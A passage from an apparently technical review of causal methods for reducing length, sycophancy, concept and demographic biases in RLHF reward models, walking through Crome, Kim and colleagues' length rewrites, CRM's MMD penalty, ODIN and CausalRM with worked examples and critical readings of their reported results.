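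RRM also ties answers that come from two different prompts. Crome instead takes two answers to the same prompt, including its own rewritten pairs, and ties them under an unrelated prompt. If a rewrite makes an answer both clearer and longer, the reward model trains on the two versions under their own prompt, where the clearer one is preferred, and may train on them again under an unrelated prompt, where they tie. Srivastava and colleagues prefer this method partly because it requires no new answers and so adds no rewriting errors.

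The method shares RRM's weakness. Both answers in a tie are always off topic, so the ties never penalise a length bonus that applies only to relevant answers. In an appendix, Srivastava and colleagues say that if a model has learned to reward bullet points, the ties teach it to do so only when the answer addresses the prompt. This is only a partial correction, because bullet points are a spurious feature and the model should not reward them in relevant answers either.

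The second method, causally aligned neutrals, keeps both answers on topic. The oracle LLM rewrites the rejected answer to match the causal content of the chosen answer, while keeping the rejected answer's style. The prompt stays the same, and the pair gets a tie label. Such a tie does penalise an on-topic bonus. If the bonus is worth 2 points and only one answer has the feature that earns it, the loss is 1.127.

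This method fails in two ways. The first is an imperfect match. Suppose the rewritten answer still contains an error, and a careful judge would pick the original chosen answer 80% of the time. A reward model that correctly predicts 80% has a tie loss of 0.916, and training pushes its prediction towards 50%, so the model learns to overlook the error.

The second failure occurs when spurious features change with the content. In the global-warming example, the chosen answer is about twice as long as the rejected one, largely because it explains more. Adding the missing explanations to the rejected answer would make it nearly as long as the chosen one, so the reward model would learn little about length from the tie. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge both problems and leave improvements to future work.

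They also describe a variant for rewritten pairs. The oracle degrades an answer, then restores the attribute it damaged, and the original and restored versions form a tie. As in RATE, this is meant to cancel the side effects of rewriting. Their account of the ablation mentions only the first form, so the variant's contribution is unknown.

The third method, plain paraphrasing, serves only as a comparison. A language model rewords an answer, and the two versions form a tie. Rewording can accidentally change the meaning, and the resulting variations may not resemble those a reward model is given in practice.

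### Which ties helped

Srivastava and colleagues compared the three kinds of tie by training pairwise ranking models on Gemma-2-9b-it. One model used the causal rewrites without ties, three each added one kind of tie, and one added an equal mix of irrelevant-query and content-aligned ties. They tested the models on RewardBench and on reWordBench, which alters RewardBench items in ways meant to preserve their meaning. The table gives each model's gain over RRM in percentage points.

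| Ties added to the causal rewrites | RewardBench average | Chat-Hard | Reasoning | reWordBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | −7.0 | +7.0 | +9.2 |
| Irrelevant query | +5.4 | +0.7 | +7.2 | +8.1 |
| Paraphrase | +3.3 | −7.6 | +6.8 | +9.9 |
| Content-aligned | +3.4 | −5.3 | +4.5 | +12.5 |
| Irrelevant query and content-aligned | +4.6 | −1.1 | +5.7 | +11.3 |

Srivastava and colleagues' figures show that some kinds of tie did not beat the causal rewrites alone, although they write in both versions of the paper that every kind did. Paraphrase and content-aligned ties left the RewardBench average slightly below that of the causal rewrites alone. Irrelevant-query ties did not help on reWordBench, where they gained 8.1 points over RRM in this comparison and 9.1 in another chart of the same method, against 9.2 without ties. As the paper reports, irrelevant-query ties did best on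 RewardBench and content-aligned ties did best on reWordBench. Only the mixture improved on the causal rewrites by more than a point on both benchmarks.

Nearly all the benefit of irrelevant-query ties on RewardBench came from Chat-Hard. With the causal rewrites alone, the model scored about 65% there, compared with 63% for the ordinary model and 72% for RRM. Adding irrelevant-query ties raised the score by 7.7 points, or about 35 of the 456 pairs. The average weights the four categories equally, so this gain added 1.9 points to it, the whole difference between 3.5 and 5.4.

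A reward model can fail on Chat-Hard's polished but off-target answers by rewarding polish even when the answer is irrelevant. Training on ties between two irrelevant answers penalises this. RRM, which also trains on mismatched prompts, scores about as well on Chat-Hard. The causal rewrites don't teach the model to stop rewarding polish in irrelevant answers, because both answers in a pair address the prompt.

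Content-aligned ties teach the model to ignore style when two relevant answers have the same content. reWordBench tests something close to this, since it changes the form of its items but keeps their meaning. Paraphrase ties seem to serve the same purpose, but they added only 0.7 points on reWordBench, while content-aligned ties added 3.3, possibly because a chosen and a rejected answer often come from different writers, so their styles differ more than those of an answer and its paraphrase.

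Despite this gain, content-aligned ties scored 2.5 points lower in Reasoning than the causal rewrites alone. Mislabelled ties could explain the loss, though the experiment does not test this. When the oracle tries to repair a faulty solution but leaves a mistake in place, the model is trained to treat the faulty and the correct solution as equally good. The mixture of the two kinds of tie scored between its components on both benchmarks, with no sign that they reinforce each other.

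RewardBench 2 tests ties on relevant answers more directly, using a subset of questions that have several equally valid answers. A good reward model should prefer any valid answer to an invalid one without strongly favouring one valid answer over another. Crome, trained with irrelevant-query ties, scored 81.9% on this subset, compared with 79.9% for RRM and 77.9% for an ordinary model. The improvement is modest, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the ties from that of the rewrites.

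### Matching length to isolate content

None of Crome's ties is designed to vary length alone. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025; AAAI 2026) focuses on length and uses a language model to change length and content separately.

In their causal graph, the prompt $X$ affects both the content $C$ and the length $L$ of an answer. Content and length together produce the text $T$, and the reward model turns the text into a score $R$. Content and length may also affect each other. Since $R$ is the reward model's own score, the graph shows where a length bias can enter, not what people value. Kim and colleagues state the goal separately:

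$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial L} \approx 0 \quad \text{while} \quad \frac{\partial R}{\partial C} \neq 0$$

The method assumes that an answer splits approximately into content and length, that a language model can change one without the other, and that any preference between two answers of about equal length reflects the quality of their content. The third assumption is the most doubtful, because answers of equal length can still differ in formatting, tone and confidence.

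"Equal length" is also a loose condition. The researchers sort answers into five bins by token count, with boundaries at 41, 98, 204 and 377, and treat answers in the same bin as equally long. Answers of 210 and 370 tokens therefore count as equally long, as do answers of 400 and 4,000 tokens, although only 5.6% of answers exceed 512 tokens.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, produces two kinds of rewrite:

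- Content-fixed rewrites keep the meaning and change the length, for example by adding or removing filler, repeating or cutting sentences, or changing the format.
- Length-fixed rewrites keep the answer in its length bin and change the content, for example by removing details or substituting other facts.

For an answer about Billy Joel's albums, a content-fixed rewrite pads the opening to "You're absolutely right, it is indeed true". A length-fixed rewrite changes a studio album from his fourth to his fifth and moves the start of his career from the 1970s to the 1980s.

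Kim and colleagues started from 50,000 preference pairs in which the preferred answer was the longer one and made about 945,000 rewrites. To check the rewrites, they trained a classifier to tell content-fixed pairs from length-fixed ones, labeling each pair by the type of rewrite GPT-4o-mini was supposed to make. When they ran the classifier on the same data, about 99% passed. This is a weak check, because a systematic mistake in the rewrites would also have been in the training labels.

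### From changed preferences to training labels

The researchers next look for pairs in which a reward model's preference depends on length. Suppose the model prefers a long answer $A$ to a short answer $B$. GPT-4o-mini rewrites $A$ as $A'$, keeping its content but matching the length of $B$. The preference flips if the model now prefers $B$ to $A'$. The researchers also lengthen $B$ to match $A$, repeat the comparison with several rewrites, and call the pair length-biased if more than half of the comparisons flip. They found that 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47%) were length-biased.

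The flips measure length bias only if the rewrites preserve content. If shortening $A$ removed facts, a model that then prefers $B$ may be responding to the missing facts. Kim and colleagues call the scoring model a reference reward model but identify it as OpenLLaMA-3B, which elsewhere in the paper is an ordinary language model. If its scoring layer was untrained, the flips would be weak evidence of how reward models judge length.

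Each length-biased pair supplies two kinds of training example:

| Pair | Winner | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A'$ and $B$ | $B$ | Same bin | Different |
| $A$ and its length-fixed rewrite $A''$ | $A$ | Same bin | Different |

The final set has 412,286 examples. The second rule assumes that every length-fixed rewrite is worse than the original, but one of the rewriting strategies is elaboration. In the Billy Joel example, elaboration adds the titles of two hit singles and the albums they come from. This arguably improves the answer, but the rule would still rank it below the original.

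Kim and colleagues summarise the intended ranking as $A'' < A' = A < B$. The training data never enforces the equality in the middle. They exclude ties, and their loss could not express one:

$$\max\big(0,\; 0.5 - r_{\text{chosen}} + r_{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

This loss is zero once the chosen answer leads by 0.5, and it requires one answer in each pair to be preferred. Every training pair therefore compares two answers in the same length bin, so a bonus that depends only on the bin cancels out. These pairs teach the model to judge content when length doesn't help, but they don't directly penalize the bonus. Training on a tie between $A$ and $A'$ would penalize it directly.

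### Results at chance level

Kim and colleagues trained three reward models on these examples. One started from plain OpenLLaMA-3B, and the other two started from an existing reward model built on it. For one of those two, they adjusted all the weights, and for the other they trained only small added matrices, a technique called LoRA. They measured accuracy on RewardBench and on Chatbot Arena pairs where the user preferred an answer at least two bins shorter than the other (length-controlled accuracy). They then trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and compared the policies' answers with those of Llama-2-7B-chat on AlpacaEval.

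| Reward model | RewardBench (%) | Length-controlled accuracy (%) | Policy's length-controlled win rate (%) | Policy's win rate (%) | Policy's average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 48.6 | 24.9 | 18.97 | 28.45 | 2,048 |
| ODIN | 49.6 | 46.3 | 12.19 | 11.34 | 1,026 |
| Plain model, new pairs | 48.6 | 50.8 | 36.06 | 30.69 | 1,072 |
| Existing model, new pairs, LoRA | 49.7 | 24.8 | Not trained | Not trained | Not trained |
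| Existing model, new pairs, all weights | 50.6 | 49.3 | 37.18 | 32.55 | 1,118 |

The existing reward model picked the longer answer in about three quarters of the pairs where users had preferred the shorter one. After full retraining, it picked the longer answer about half the time. Kim and colleagues conclude that their method reduces length bias without harming general performance.

However, a model that scored answers at random would also get about 50% on both tests, and none of the five models did clearly better than that on RewardBench. The fully retrained model scored between 49.1% and 52.9% in each of the four categories. On RewardBench 2, where guessing among four answers gives 25%, the five averages ranged from 21.9% to 28.8%. These tests give almost no evidence that the retrained model recognises good answers, although it no longer favours long ones.

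Training on equal-length pairs with LoRA left length-controlled accuracy unchanged at 24.8%, which fits the concern about these pairs. Training all the weights removed the preference for length but also cut accuracy on RewardBench's Chat category from 71.8% to 49.1%, so the preference may have disappeared along with much of the model's earlier scoring behaviour.

The policy results are much stronger. With the fully retrained reward model, the length-controlled win rate rose from 18.97% to 37.18%, and answers became 45% shorter. The uncorrected win rate also rose, by 4.1 points, even though the AlpacaEval judge tends to favour long answers. Shorter answers alone don't explain the gain, since ODIN's policy wrote answers of similar length and won far less often. The reward model may have learned something useful about OpenLLaMA's own answers that RewardBench does not measure, but Kim and colleagues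 do not explain how a reward model with chance-level accuracy trained a better policy.

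## Matching reward distributions across groups

Crome and the method of Kim and colleagues both need a language model that can change one property of an answer and leave the rest alone. CRM needs no rewritten answers. Wang and colleagues use a statistical consequence of counterfactual invariance instead. If the spurious feature $Z$ has no effect on any answer's reward, then, under certain assumptions about how the data arose, the reward model's output is independent of $Z$:

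$$f(T) \perp Z$$

Here $T$ is the prompt with its answer and $f(T)$ is the reward model's output. When $Z$ is length, the condition means that long and short answers receive the same distribution of rewards. A developer can compare the two distributions on ordinary preference data and add a penalty to the training loss when they differ.

### Measuring the gap between two sets of scores

CRM measures the gap with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which statisticians use to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. Take any function $g$, apply it to every score in both groups, and compare the two averages. If the distributions are equal, the averages agree for every $g$. The MMD is the largest gap that any function in a chosen family can produce:

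$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \sup_{\|g\| \le 1} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[g(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[g(y)] \Big)$$

*Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) includes the limit $\|g\| \le 1$ in its definition, but Wang and colleagues' formula refers only to "a class of functions". Without such a limit, multiplying $g$ by 10 would multiply the gap by 10, so the MMD between any two different distributions could be infinite.

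Nobody has to search through the functions. The family comes from a kernel $k(a,b)$, a measure of how similar two scores are, and the squared MMD reduces to three averages, as in *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021):

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each group, and the third is twice the average similarity between groups. Wang and colleagues suggest a Gaussian kernel of width $h$, $k(a,b) = e^{-(a-b)^2/2h^2}$.

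Suppose two short answers score 0 and 1, and two long answers score 1 and 2. With $h = 1$, equal scores have similarity 1, scores one point apart have similarity 0.607, and scores two points apart have similarity 0.135. Within each group, the average similarity over the four ordered pairs is $(1 + 1 + 0.607 + 0.607)/4 = 0.803$. Between the groups, it is $(0.607 + 0.135 + 1 + 0.607)/4 = 0.587$. The squared MMD is $0.803 + 0.803 - 2(0.587) = 0.43$. If both long answers' scores drop by 1, the groups have the same scores and the squared MMD falls to 0.

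This estimate also pairs each score with itself, which biases it upwards. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) describes the unbiased version, which leaves those pairs out. With only two answers per group, the unbiased version is very noisy, giving 0.04 before the drop and −0.39 after it.

The kernel determines which differences between distributions the MMD detects. A linear kernel, $k(a,b) = ab$, compares only the means, so it gives an MMD of 0 for the groups {0, 2} and {1, 1}, while the Gaussian kernel gives a squared MMD of 0.35. A kernel is called characteristic if the MMD is zero only when the distributions are equal. According to *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026), the Gaussian kernel is characteristic and the linear kernel is not.

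Widening the kernel to $h = 10$ shrinks the gap in the worked example from 0.43 to 0.01, so the same penalty weight would have far less effect. A common rule sets the width to the median distance between all pairs of observations, which is 1 for these four scores. Wang and colleagues list the penalty weight in their training settings, but not the kernel width.

### The full loss

Length takes many values, so CRM sorts the answers into $M$ bins and compares every bin with every other. The complete training loss is

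$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big] + \lambda \sum_{m,m' \in [M]} \mathrm{MMD}\big(p_m(r),\, p_{m'}(r)\big)$$

where $p_m(r)$ is the distribution of rewards in bin $m$, and the MMD term is the squared version. For length, the researchers tried 10, 20 and 30 bins, which means 45, 190 and 435 different pairs of bins.

The penalty acts much like the tied pairs of the previous section. It shrinks the bias but never quite removes it. Without correction, the same length-only model gives long answers a lead of 0.41. If all short answers go in one bin and all long ones in another, with a Gaussian kernel of width 1 and the pair of bins counted once, $\lambda = 0.1$ lowers the lead to about 0.22 and $\lambda = 1$ to about 0.04.

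Small bins also inflate the penalty. In the length experiment, each training batch held 128 preference pairs, or 256 answers. With 30 bins, that averages fewer than nine answers per bin. If rewards follow a standard normal distribution, the biased estimate for two bins of four answers each averages 0.21 even when length has no effect. A model can lower this part of the penalty by moving its rewards closer together, but this also weakens its preferences for good answers over bad ones.

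In their text, Wang and colleagues apply the MMD to $f(T)$, which they define as the latent representation, the list of numbers from which the last layer computes the reward. In their final loss, given above, they apply it to the reward itself. The latent version is stricter, because if the representation is independent of length, so is any reward computed from it, but a reward can be independent of length even when the representation encodes length. Penalising only the reward therefore lets the model use length as context, for instance to judge whether an answer is as short as the user asked.

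An appendix extends the method to DPO by applying the penalty to the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, grouped by bin. The log of this ratio, which DPO uses in place of a reward, would be safer because the raw ratio can span many orders of magnitude for long answers.

### Independent overall, or only given the label?

Counterfactual invariance alone does not imply $f(T) \perp Z$. Veitch and colleagues show that the right condition depends on how the data arose. An invariant model uses only the part of the text that $Z$ does not influence, and we can check whether that part is independent of $Z$ by applying d-separation to each causal graph.

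| How the data arose | Path between $Z$ and the part it does not influence | What invariance implies |
|---|---|---|
| The text causes the label, and a common cause may link $Z$ to the label | Blocked, because the label is a collider | $f(T) \perp Z$ |
| The text causes the label, and the dataset was selected by $Z$ and the label | Open, because selection conditions on an effect of the label | $f(T) \perp Z$ given the label |
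| The label causes the text | Open, because it runs through the label | $f(T) \perp Z$ given the label |

The second row holds only if the association is purely spurious and no common cause links $Z$ to the label. Otherwise, conditioning on the label would open other paths.

For example, readers vote on whether a product review is helpful after reading it, so the text causes the label. The first row applies if the only link between sentiment and votes is a common cause, such as the type of product. A film's star rating reflects an opinion that the reviewer then puts into words, so the label causes the text and the third row applies.

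CRM has two versions, one for each condition. The unconditional version compares bins across all answers, while the conditional version applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected answers. Wang and colleagues justify the conditional version by saying that developers mostly care about a model's ability to produce the chosen answers.

Their own causal graph supports the unconditional version. A judge chooses after reading the answers, so the text causes the label, and the judge's bias adds an arrow from $Z$ to the label. The label is therefore a collider, and conditioning on it creates a correlation between length and quality, as with the curator who kept only long or accurate answers. A reward model that scores quality perfectly would then give the short chosen answers higher rewards on average than the long ones, and the conditional penalty would raise its loss for doing so.

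Veitch and colleagues tested what happens when the penalty does not match the graph. They fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to predict whether clothing reviews had high star ratings, after attaching one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the". The suffix was correlated with the rating in the training data, and the data followed the third row of the table. Swapping the suffix gave a true counterfactual for every review. The swap changed the predicted label for 1.4% of reviews with the matching conditional penalty, and for 2.8% at best with the unconditional penalty. Strong unconditional penalties also greatly reduced accuracy. On natural reviews where the label caused the text, the unconditional penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped sentiment words.

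They also give a reason to want invariance beyond passing such tests. Under assumptions close to those in the table, the invariant model with the lowest training loss remains the best invariant model when the spurious association changes. In one experiment, a classifier trained without a penalty did worse than chance once the association between sentiment and helpfulness reversed. The theorem covers only changes in a common cause or in selection. Reinforcement learning changes how the answers are written, so the guarantee does not extend to a policy trained on the reward.

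### What a zero penalty allows

Both conditions are necessary but not sufficient for invariance. In the earlier example, two answers swap rewards when their lengths change, so the distributions stay equal although both rewards change. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, show how many such changes equal distributions can leave undetected. Suppose the reward is either high or low, and half the long answers and half the short answers receive the high reward. Each answer is one of four types: always high, always low, high only when long, or high only when short. If the last two types are equally common, their effects cancel, and their combined share can be anything from 0 to 100% without changing the observed data. The reward can therefore be perfectly independent of length even when length determines the reward of every answer.

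Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions bounds the probability that an output stays the same. They also show that in almost all models with discrete variables, the only invariant functions are those whose inputs do not depend on $Z$. So if every part of an answer depends on its length, a reward strictly invariant to length can depend only on the prompt, and it would score all answers to a prompt equally.

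Adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to one prompt does not change the preference loss, so a reward model can use that constant to cancel the penalty. Ordinary classifiers cannot do this. In the following made-up data, all eight answers are equally good.

| Pairs | Lengths | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | One long, one short | Long 1, short 0 |
| 1 | Both long | 0 and 0 |
| 1 | Both short | 1 and 1 |

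The long answers receive 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the short ones 0, 0, 1 and 1. The distributions match and the unconditional penalty is zero, yet the model prefers the longer answer in every mixed pair with probability 0.73. It only has to give lower rewards overall to prompts that call for long answers. The conditional penalty would be nonzero if the longer answer won both mixed pairs, since the chosen long answers would score 1, 1 and 0 and the chosen short answer 1. Comparing rewards only among answers to the same prompt would prevent this, but preference datasets usually have just two answers per prompt.

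### When long answers really are better

The penalty can also remove a difference that the reward should reflect. In the worked example, the long answers scored 1 and 2, and the short answers scored 0 and 1. The table gives two possible explanations for the difference.

| Answer | Score before | Score after matching | True quality if the extra point is length bias | True quality if long answers are better |
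|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Long D | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Matching the distributions corrects every score if the extra point was a bonus for length, but it damages scores that were right if the long answers were better. In that case, long D now ties with short B, although it is better. Long C has the same quality as short B but now wins against it with a probability of only 0.27, so the penalty has created a bias against length. Both explanations fit the same scores and the same squared MMD of 0.43.

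Veitch and colleagues call this the main limitation of their approach. The penalty discards more information than it should when a common cause links $Z$ to the part of the text that $Z$ does not influence, as effort does for the careful writers. Conditioning on the label does not solve this, because long chosen answers may still be better than short chosen ones.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much accuracy matching could lose. It reweighted training data by length alone, with no MMD penalty, and tested the resulting reward model on RM-Bench, where the better answer has the more elaborate style in Easy items and the plainer style in Hard items. Accuracy rose by 30 points on Hard items, to 72.0%, but fell by 41 points on Easy items, to 46.3%. On RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 9.4 points, compared with 1.5 for the paper's more selective reweighting. The length-only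 version was a deliberately crude probe with untuned strength, so a well-chosen $\lambda$ should reduce accuracy less.

Penalty strength mattered in the same way in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, which uses a different penalty. A small weight left the bias in place, a moderate one reduced it and gave the best RewardBench accuracy, and a large one removed it but also greatly reduced the model's accuracy.

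### Flattery

Wang and colleagues tested CRM on four biases. For each, they fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on suitable answers, trained reward models from it with and without the penalty, and then trained policies with PPO.

For sycophancy, they used 1,727 questions and split the planted phrase, "Yes, you are right.", 80/20 between chosen and rejected answers. They sampled 50 answers to each test prompt from each policy and counted the prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase. They averaged the figures over three PPO runs.

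| Reward model | Prompts with the phrase in all 50 answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67 |
| Unconditional CRM | 62.64 |
| Conditional CRM | 19.78 |

The conditional version did much better, as Veitch and colleagues' analysis would predict. The researchers added the phrase according to the label, so the label is a cause of $Z$, and an invariant model's output should be independent of the phrase only once the label is fixed. A perfect model that scores correct answers 1 and wrong ones 0 would give 1 to 80% of answers with the phrase and 20% of those without it. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, its squared MMD is 0.28 unconditionally and 0 conditional on the label, so the unconditional penalty pushes the model away from the right solution. The conditional version may lose this advantage in naturally collected preferences, where the judge reads the phrase before choosing.

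The measure also makes the improvement hard to interpret, because a prompt counts only if all 50 of its answers contain the phrase. If every answer contained the phrase with the same probability, independently of the others, 19.78% would correspond to about 97% of answers still containing it, compared with 99.8% for the ordinary reward model. If instead the policy always used the phrase on a fifth of prompts and never on the rest, only about 20% of answers would contain it. Reporting the share of individual answers with the phrase would have shown how large the improvement was.

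An independent test gives clearer evidence that the penalty works on planted phrases. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* planted "Sure, here is the response:" in the same 80/20 pattern in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. It then added the phrase to 30% of all test answers and measured accuracy on the pairs. An ordinary reward model scored 59.2%, down from 70.6% when trained without the phrase. The model trained with the MMD penalty scored 67.1%. On four other datasets, the ordinary model averaged 53.9% and the model with the penalty 57.9%, compared with 59.7% for training without the phrase. In both cases the penalty recovered about 70% of the lost accuracy.

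### Length

In the length experiments, Wang and colleagues trained on preference pairs from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset of instructions and answers. They tried 60 combinations of settings, covering three numbers of bins, five values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 100 and four strengths of the KL term in PPO. The baseline was an ordinary reward model with a length penalty added during PPO, for which they tried 56 combinations. This comparison is fairer than most because they also tuned the baseline's length correction.

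The evaluation compared each policy's answers with those of the starting model and plotted the score against answer length. Both versions of CRM had higher average curves than the baseline and a better Pareto front, the set of runs that no other run beats on both measures. The results appear only as plots, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. The score also exaggerates differences because it is 50 plus the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. A policy that wins 60% of comparisons and loses 40% scores 70.

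The researchers then had each reward model rank 50 answers to every prompt. As $\lambda$ grew, shorter answers moved up the ranking. This is good evidence that the penalty changed preferences among answers to the same prompt, rather than just adjusting rewards from prompt to prompt. The researchers interpret the shift as a reduced length bias, but we would also expect it if a large $\lambda$ pushed the model past neutral towards short answers. A reward model that ignored length would show no trend towards longer or shorter answers, apart from any real link between length and quality.

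The MMD is the same whichever group scores higher, so the penalty also applies to models that undervalue long answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning* tested the penalty on mathematical reasoning, where ordinary reward models had this bias. Accuracy rose from 67.9% to 69.3% on the original test sets and from 83.0% to 83.6% on five others. The ordinary model's scores varied by about 0.3 points between training runs, so the first gain is probably real, but the second may not be. After normalisation, average reward still had a standard deviation of 0.09 across length groups, compared with 0.12 for ODIN.

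### Concepts in reviews

Concept bias is a classifier's tendency to link a topic to a label. Wang and colleagues used reviews from Yelp, IMDB and Amazon's shoe department, each annotated with three concepts, such as price, service and food for Yelp. They filtered the data so that every positive review was linked to the same concept. They turned the reviews into preference pairs, with a prompt to classify a review's sentiment, the correct label as the chosen answer and the wrong label as the rejected one.

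They report accuracy on reviews with and without the concept, and Bias@C, which is positive if the model leans towards "positive" when the concept appears and negative if it leans the other way. The table shows averages over the three concepts in each dataset, using the absolute value of Bias@C.

| Dataset | Reward model | Accuracy without the concept (%) | Accuracy with the concept (%) | Size of Bias@C |
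|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Ordinary | 69.0 | 70.1 | 13.9 |
| Yelp | Conditional CRM | 98.1 | 98.6 | 0.6 |
| Yelp | Unconditional CRM | 97.2 | 97.7 | 3.8 |
| IMDB | Ordinary | 74.4 | 73.9 | 18.2 |
| IMDB | Conditional CRM | 60.6 | 57.6 | 6.2 |
| IMDB | Unconditional CRM | 87.9 | 88.0 | 11.7 |
| Amazon | Ordinary | 59.5 | 67.0 | 9.9 |
| Amazon | Conditional CRM | 84.2 | 82.4 | 1.8 |
| Amazon | Unconditional CRM | 58.3 | 65.3 | 2.3 |

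Both versions reduced the bias on all three datasets, and the conditional version had the smaller bias for eight of the nine concepts. It used weaker penalties, of 0.1 to 0.3, compared with 0.5 to 3 for the unconditional version.

One reason may be that the concept belongs to the review, which is part of the prompt, so the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt always fall in the same group. Suppose half the reviews that mention food are positive and all the others are negative. A model that relies entirely on the shortcut gives 1 to "positive" and 0 to "negative" when a review mentions food, and the reverse when it doesn't. Each group then contains equal numbers of 1s and 0s, so the unconditional penalty is zero. The conditional penalty is positive because the chosen answers score 1 only half the time for food reviews but always for the others. This does not explain why the unconditional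 penalty still reduced the bias and raised accuracy so much on Yelp and IMDB.

The conditional version's accuracy on IMDB was 14 to 16 points lower than the ordinary reward model's. At 58% to 61%, it was not far above the roughly 50% expected from random guessing between two labels. Some of the reduction in bias may reflect this, because a classifier that guesses at random has no concept bias. The conditional penalty on IMDB was also three times as strong as on the other two datasets, and Veitch and colleagues found that an excessive penalty can make a model give the same prediction for every input. Wang and colleagues leave the trade-off to future work.

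### Discrimination

For discrimination, the researchers kept the 35,567 HH-RLHF samples that contain words associated with demographic groups and sorted these samples into 60 bins, one for each combination of four age groups, three gender groups and five racial groups. Here Veitch and colleagues' two conditions match well-known definitions of fairness, with independence from the group overall being demographic parity and independence given the label being equalized odds.

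The test was Discrim-eval, Anthropic's set of questions about 70 decisions, such as whether a patient should have priority for a kidney transplant. The explicit version states the person's age, race and gender. The implicit version gives an age and a name that suggests race and gender. Only these details vary between questions on the same decision, so this experiment comes closest of the four to testing counterfactual invariance directly, although it tests the policy and not the reward model. The scores are coefficients from a statistical model of the decisions, and lower values mean less discrimination.

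| Model | Explicit average | Implicit, gender | Implicit, race | Implicit, age | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.007 | 0.227 | 0.251 | 0.523 | 0.171 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.018 | 0.181 | 0.230 | 0.261 | 0.121 |
| Conditional CRM | 0.009 | 0.264 | 0.181 | 0.060 | 0.084 |
| Unconditional CRM | 0.009 | 0.070 | 0.213 | 0.036 | 0.058 |

The unconditional version did best overall. Much of the gain for both versions came from implicit questions about age. The unconditional version improved only slightly on race, and the conditional version was worse on gender than the ordinary reward model. On explicit questions, all scores were close to zero, and the model before PPO had the lowest average.

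The bins are a rough measure of the feature. The researchers assigned samples by keyword, and words such as "old", "white" and "black" often have nothing to do with people. Their list also puts "gay" and "lesbian" under non-binary gender. A conversation that mentions only someone's age has no obvious bin, because each bin also requires a gender and a race. For demographic details, a developer could avoid the bins by swapping the words, which is much easier than changing an answer's length. An appendix to the paper sketches this approach.

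To check general quality, Wang and colleagues had a GPT-4 model compare the policies' answers to 1,000 HH-RLHF prompts with those of the policy trained on the ordinary reward model. They report that the penalty had little effect on the win rate across the values of $\lambda$ they tried.

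## Constraining what the model represents and which pairs it learns from

CRM's penalty requires a developer to name a spurious feature and sort answers by it. Other methods constrain the internal representation from which the model computes the reward, or change how much each preference pair counts in training. Most of them aim to work without a list of spurious features, so they need another way to separate those features from quality.

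### ODIN: a length head to throw away

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the reward model two output layers, or heads, that read the same internal representation. One produces a quality reward $r^Q$ and the other a length reward $r^L$. The preference loss applies to their sum, and a further term controls how each relates to the number of tokens $L$:

$$|\rho(r^Q, L)| - \rho(r^L, L)$$

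Here $\rho$ is the correlation across a training batch. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality reward is uncorrelated with length and the length reward is perfectly correlated with it. Another term pushes the two heads' weights to be orthogonal. The length head accounts for whatever length predicts about the labels, so training pushes the quality head less toward using length. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality head. Liu and colleagues call ODIN a special case of RRM's causal graph in which length is the only artifact.

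On held-out pairs from OpenAssistant, a public set of human-rated conversations, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the quality head was still much more accurate on pairs where people preferred the longer answer (82.4%) than on the others (45.4%). The ordinary model scored 86.8% and 39.3%. Longer answers may often be better, which would explain part of the remaining gap. Some length bias could also remain, because the correlation across a whole batch can be zero while the model still scores the longer answer to each prompt higher. CRM's unconditional penalty has the same limitation.

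Chen and colleagues supervise the length head because, as they note, earlier work proved that hidden factors cannot be separated without supervision unless suitable assumptions are made about both the model and the data. CausalRM tries to separate these factors without naming any feature.

### CausalRM: two sets of hidden numbers

Yupei Yang and colleagues propose CausalRM in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. In their causal graph, the prompt and answer determine causal factors $z^c$ and non-causal factors $z^{nc}$. In an ordinary reward model, both sets of factors have arrows to the reward. CausalRM is meant to remove the arrow from $z^{nc}$.

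The language model first turns the prompt and answer into an embedding $h$, a long list of numbers. Separate linear layers convert $h$ into 128 numbers for $z^c$ and 512 for $z^{nc}$, with some random noise added during training. The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in $z^c$ alone. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_c\,\mathrm{KL}_c + \lambda_{nc}\,\mathrm{KL}_{nc} + \lambda_{\text{rec}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} - \lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

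| Term | What it measures | Purpose | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ | Ordinary preference loss, computed from $z^c$ | Make $z^c$ predict the labels | 1 |
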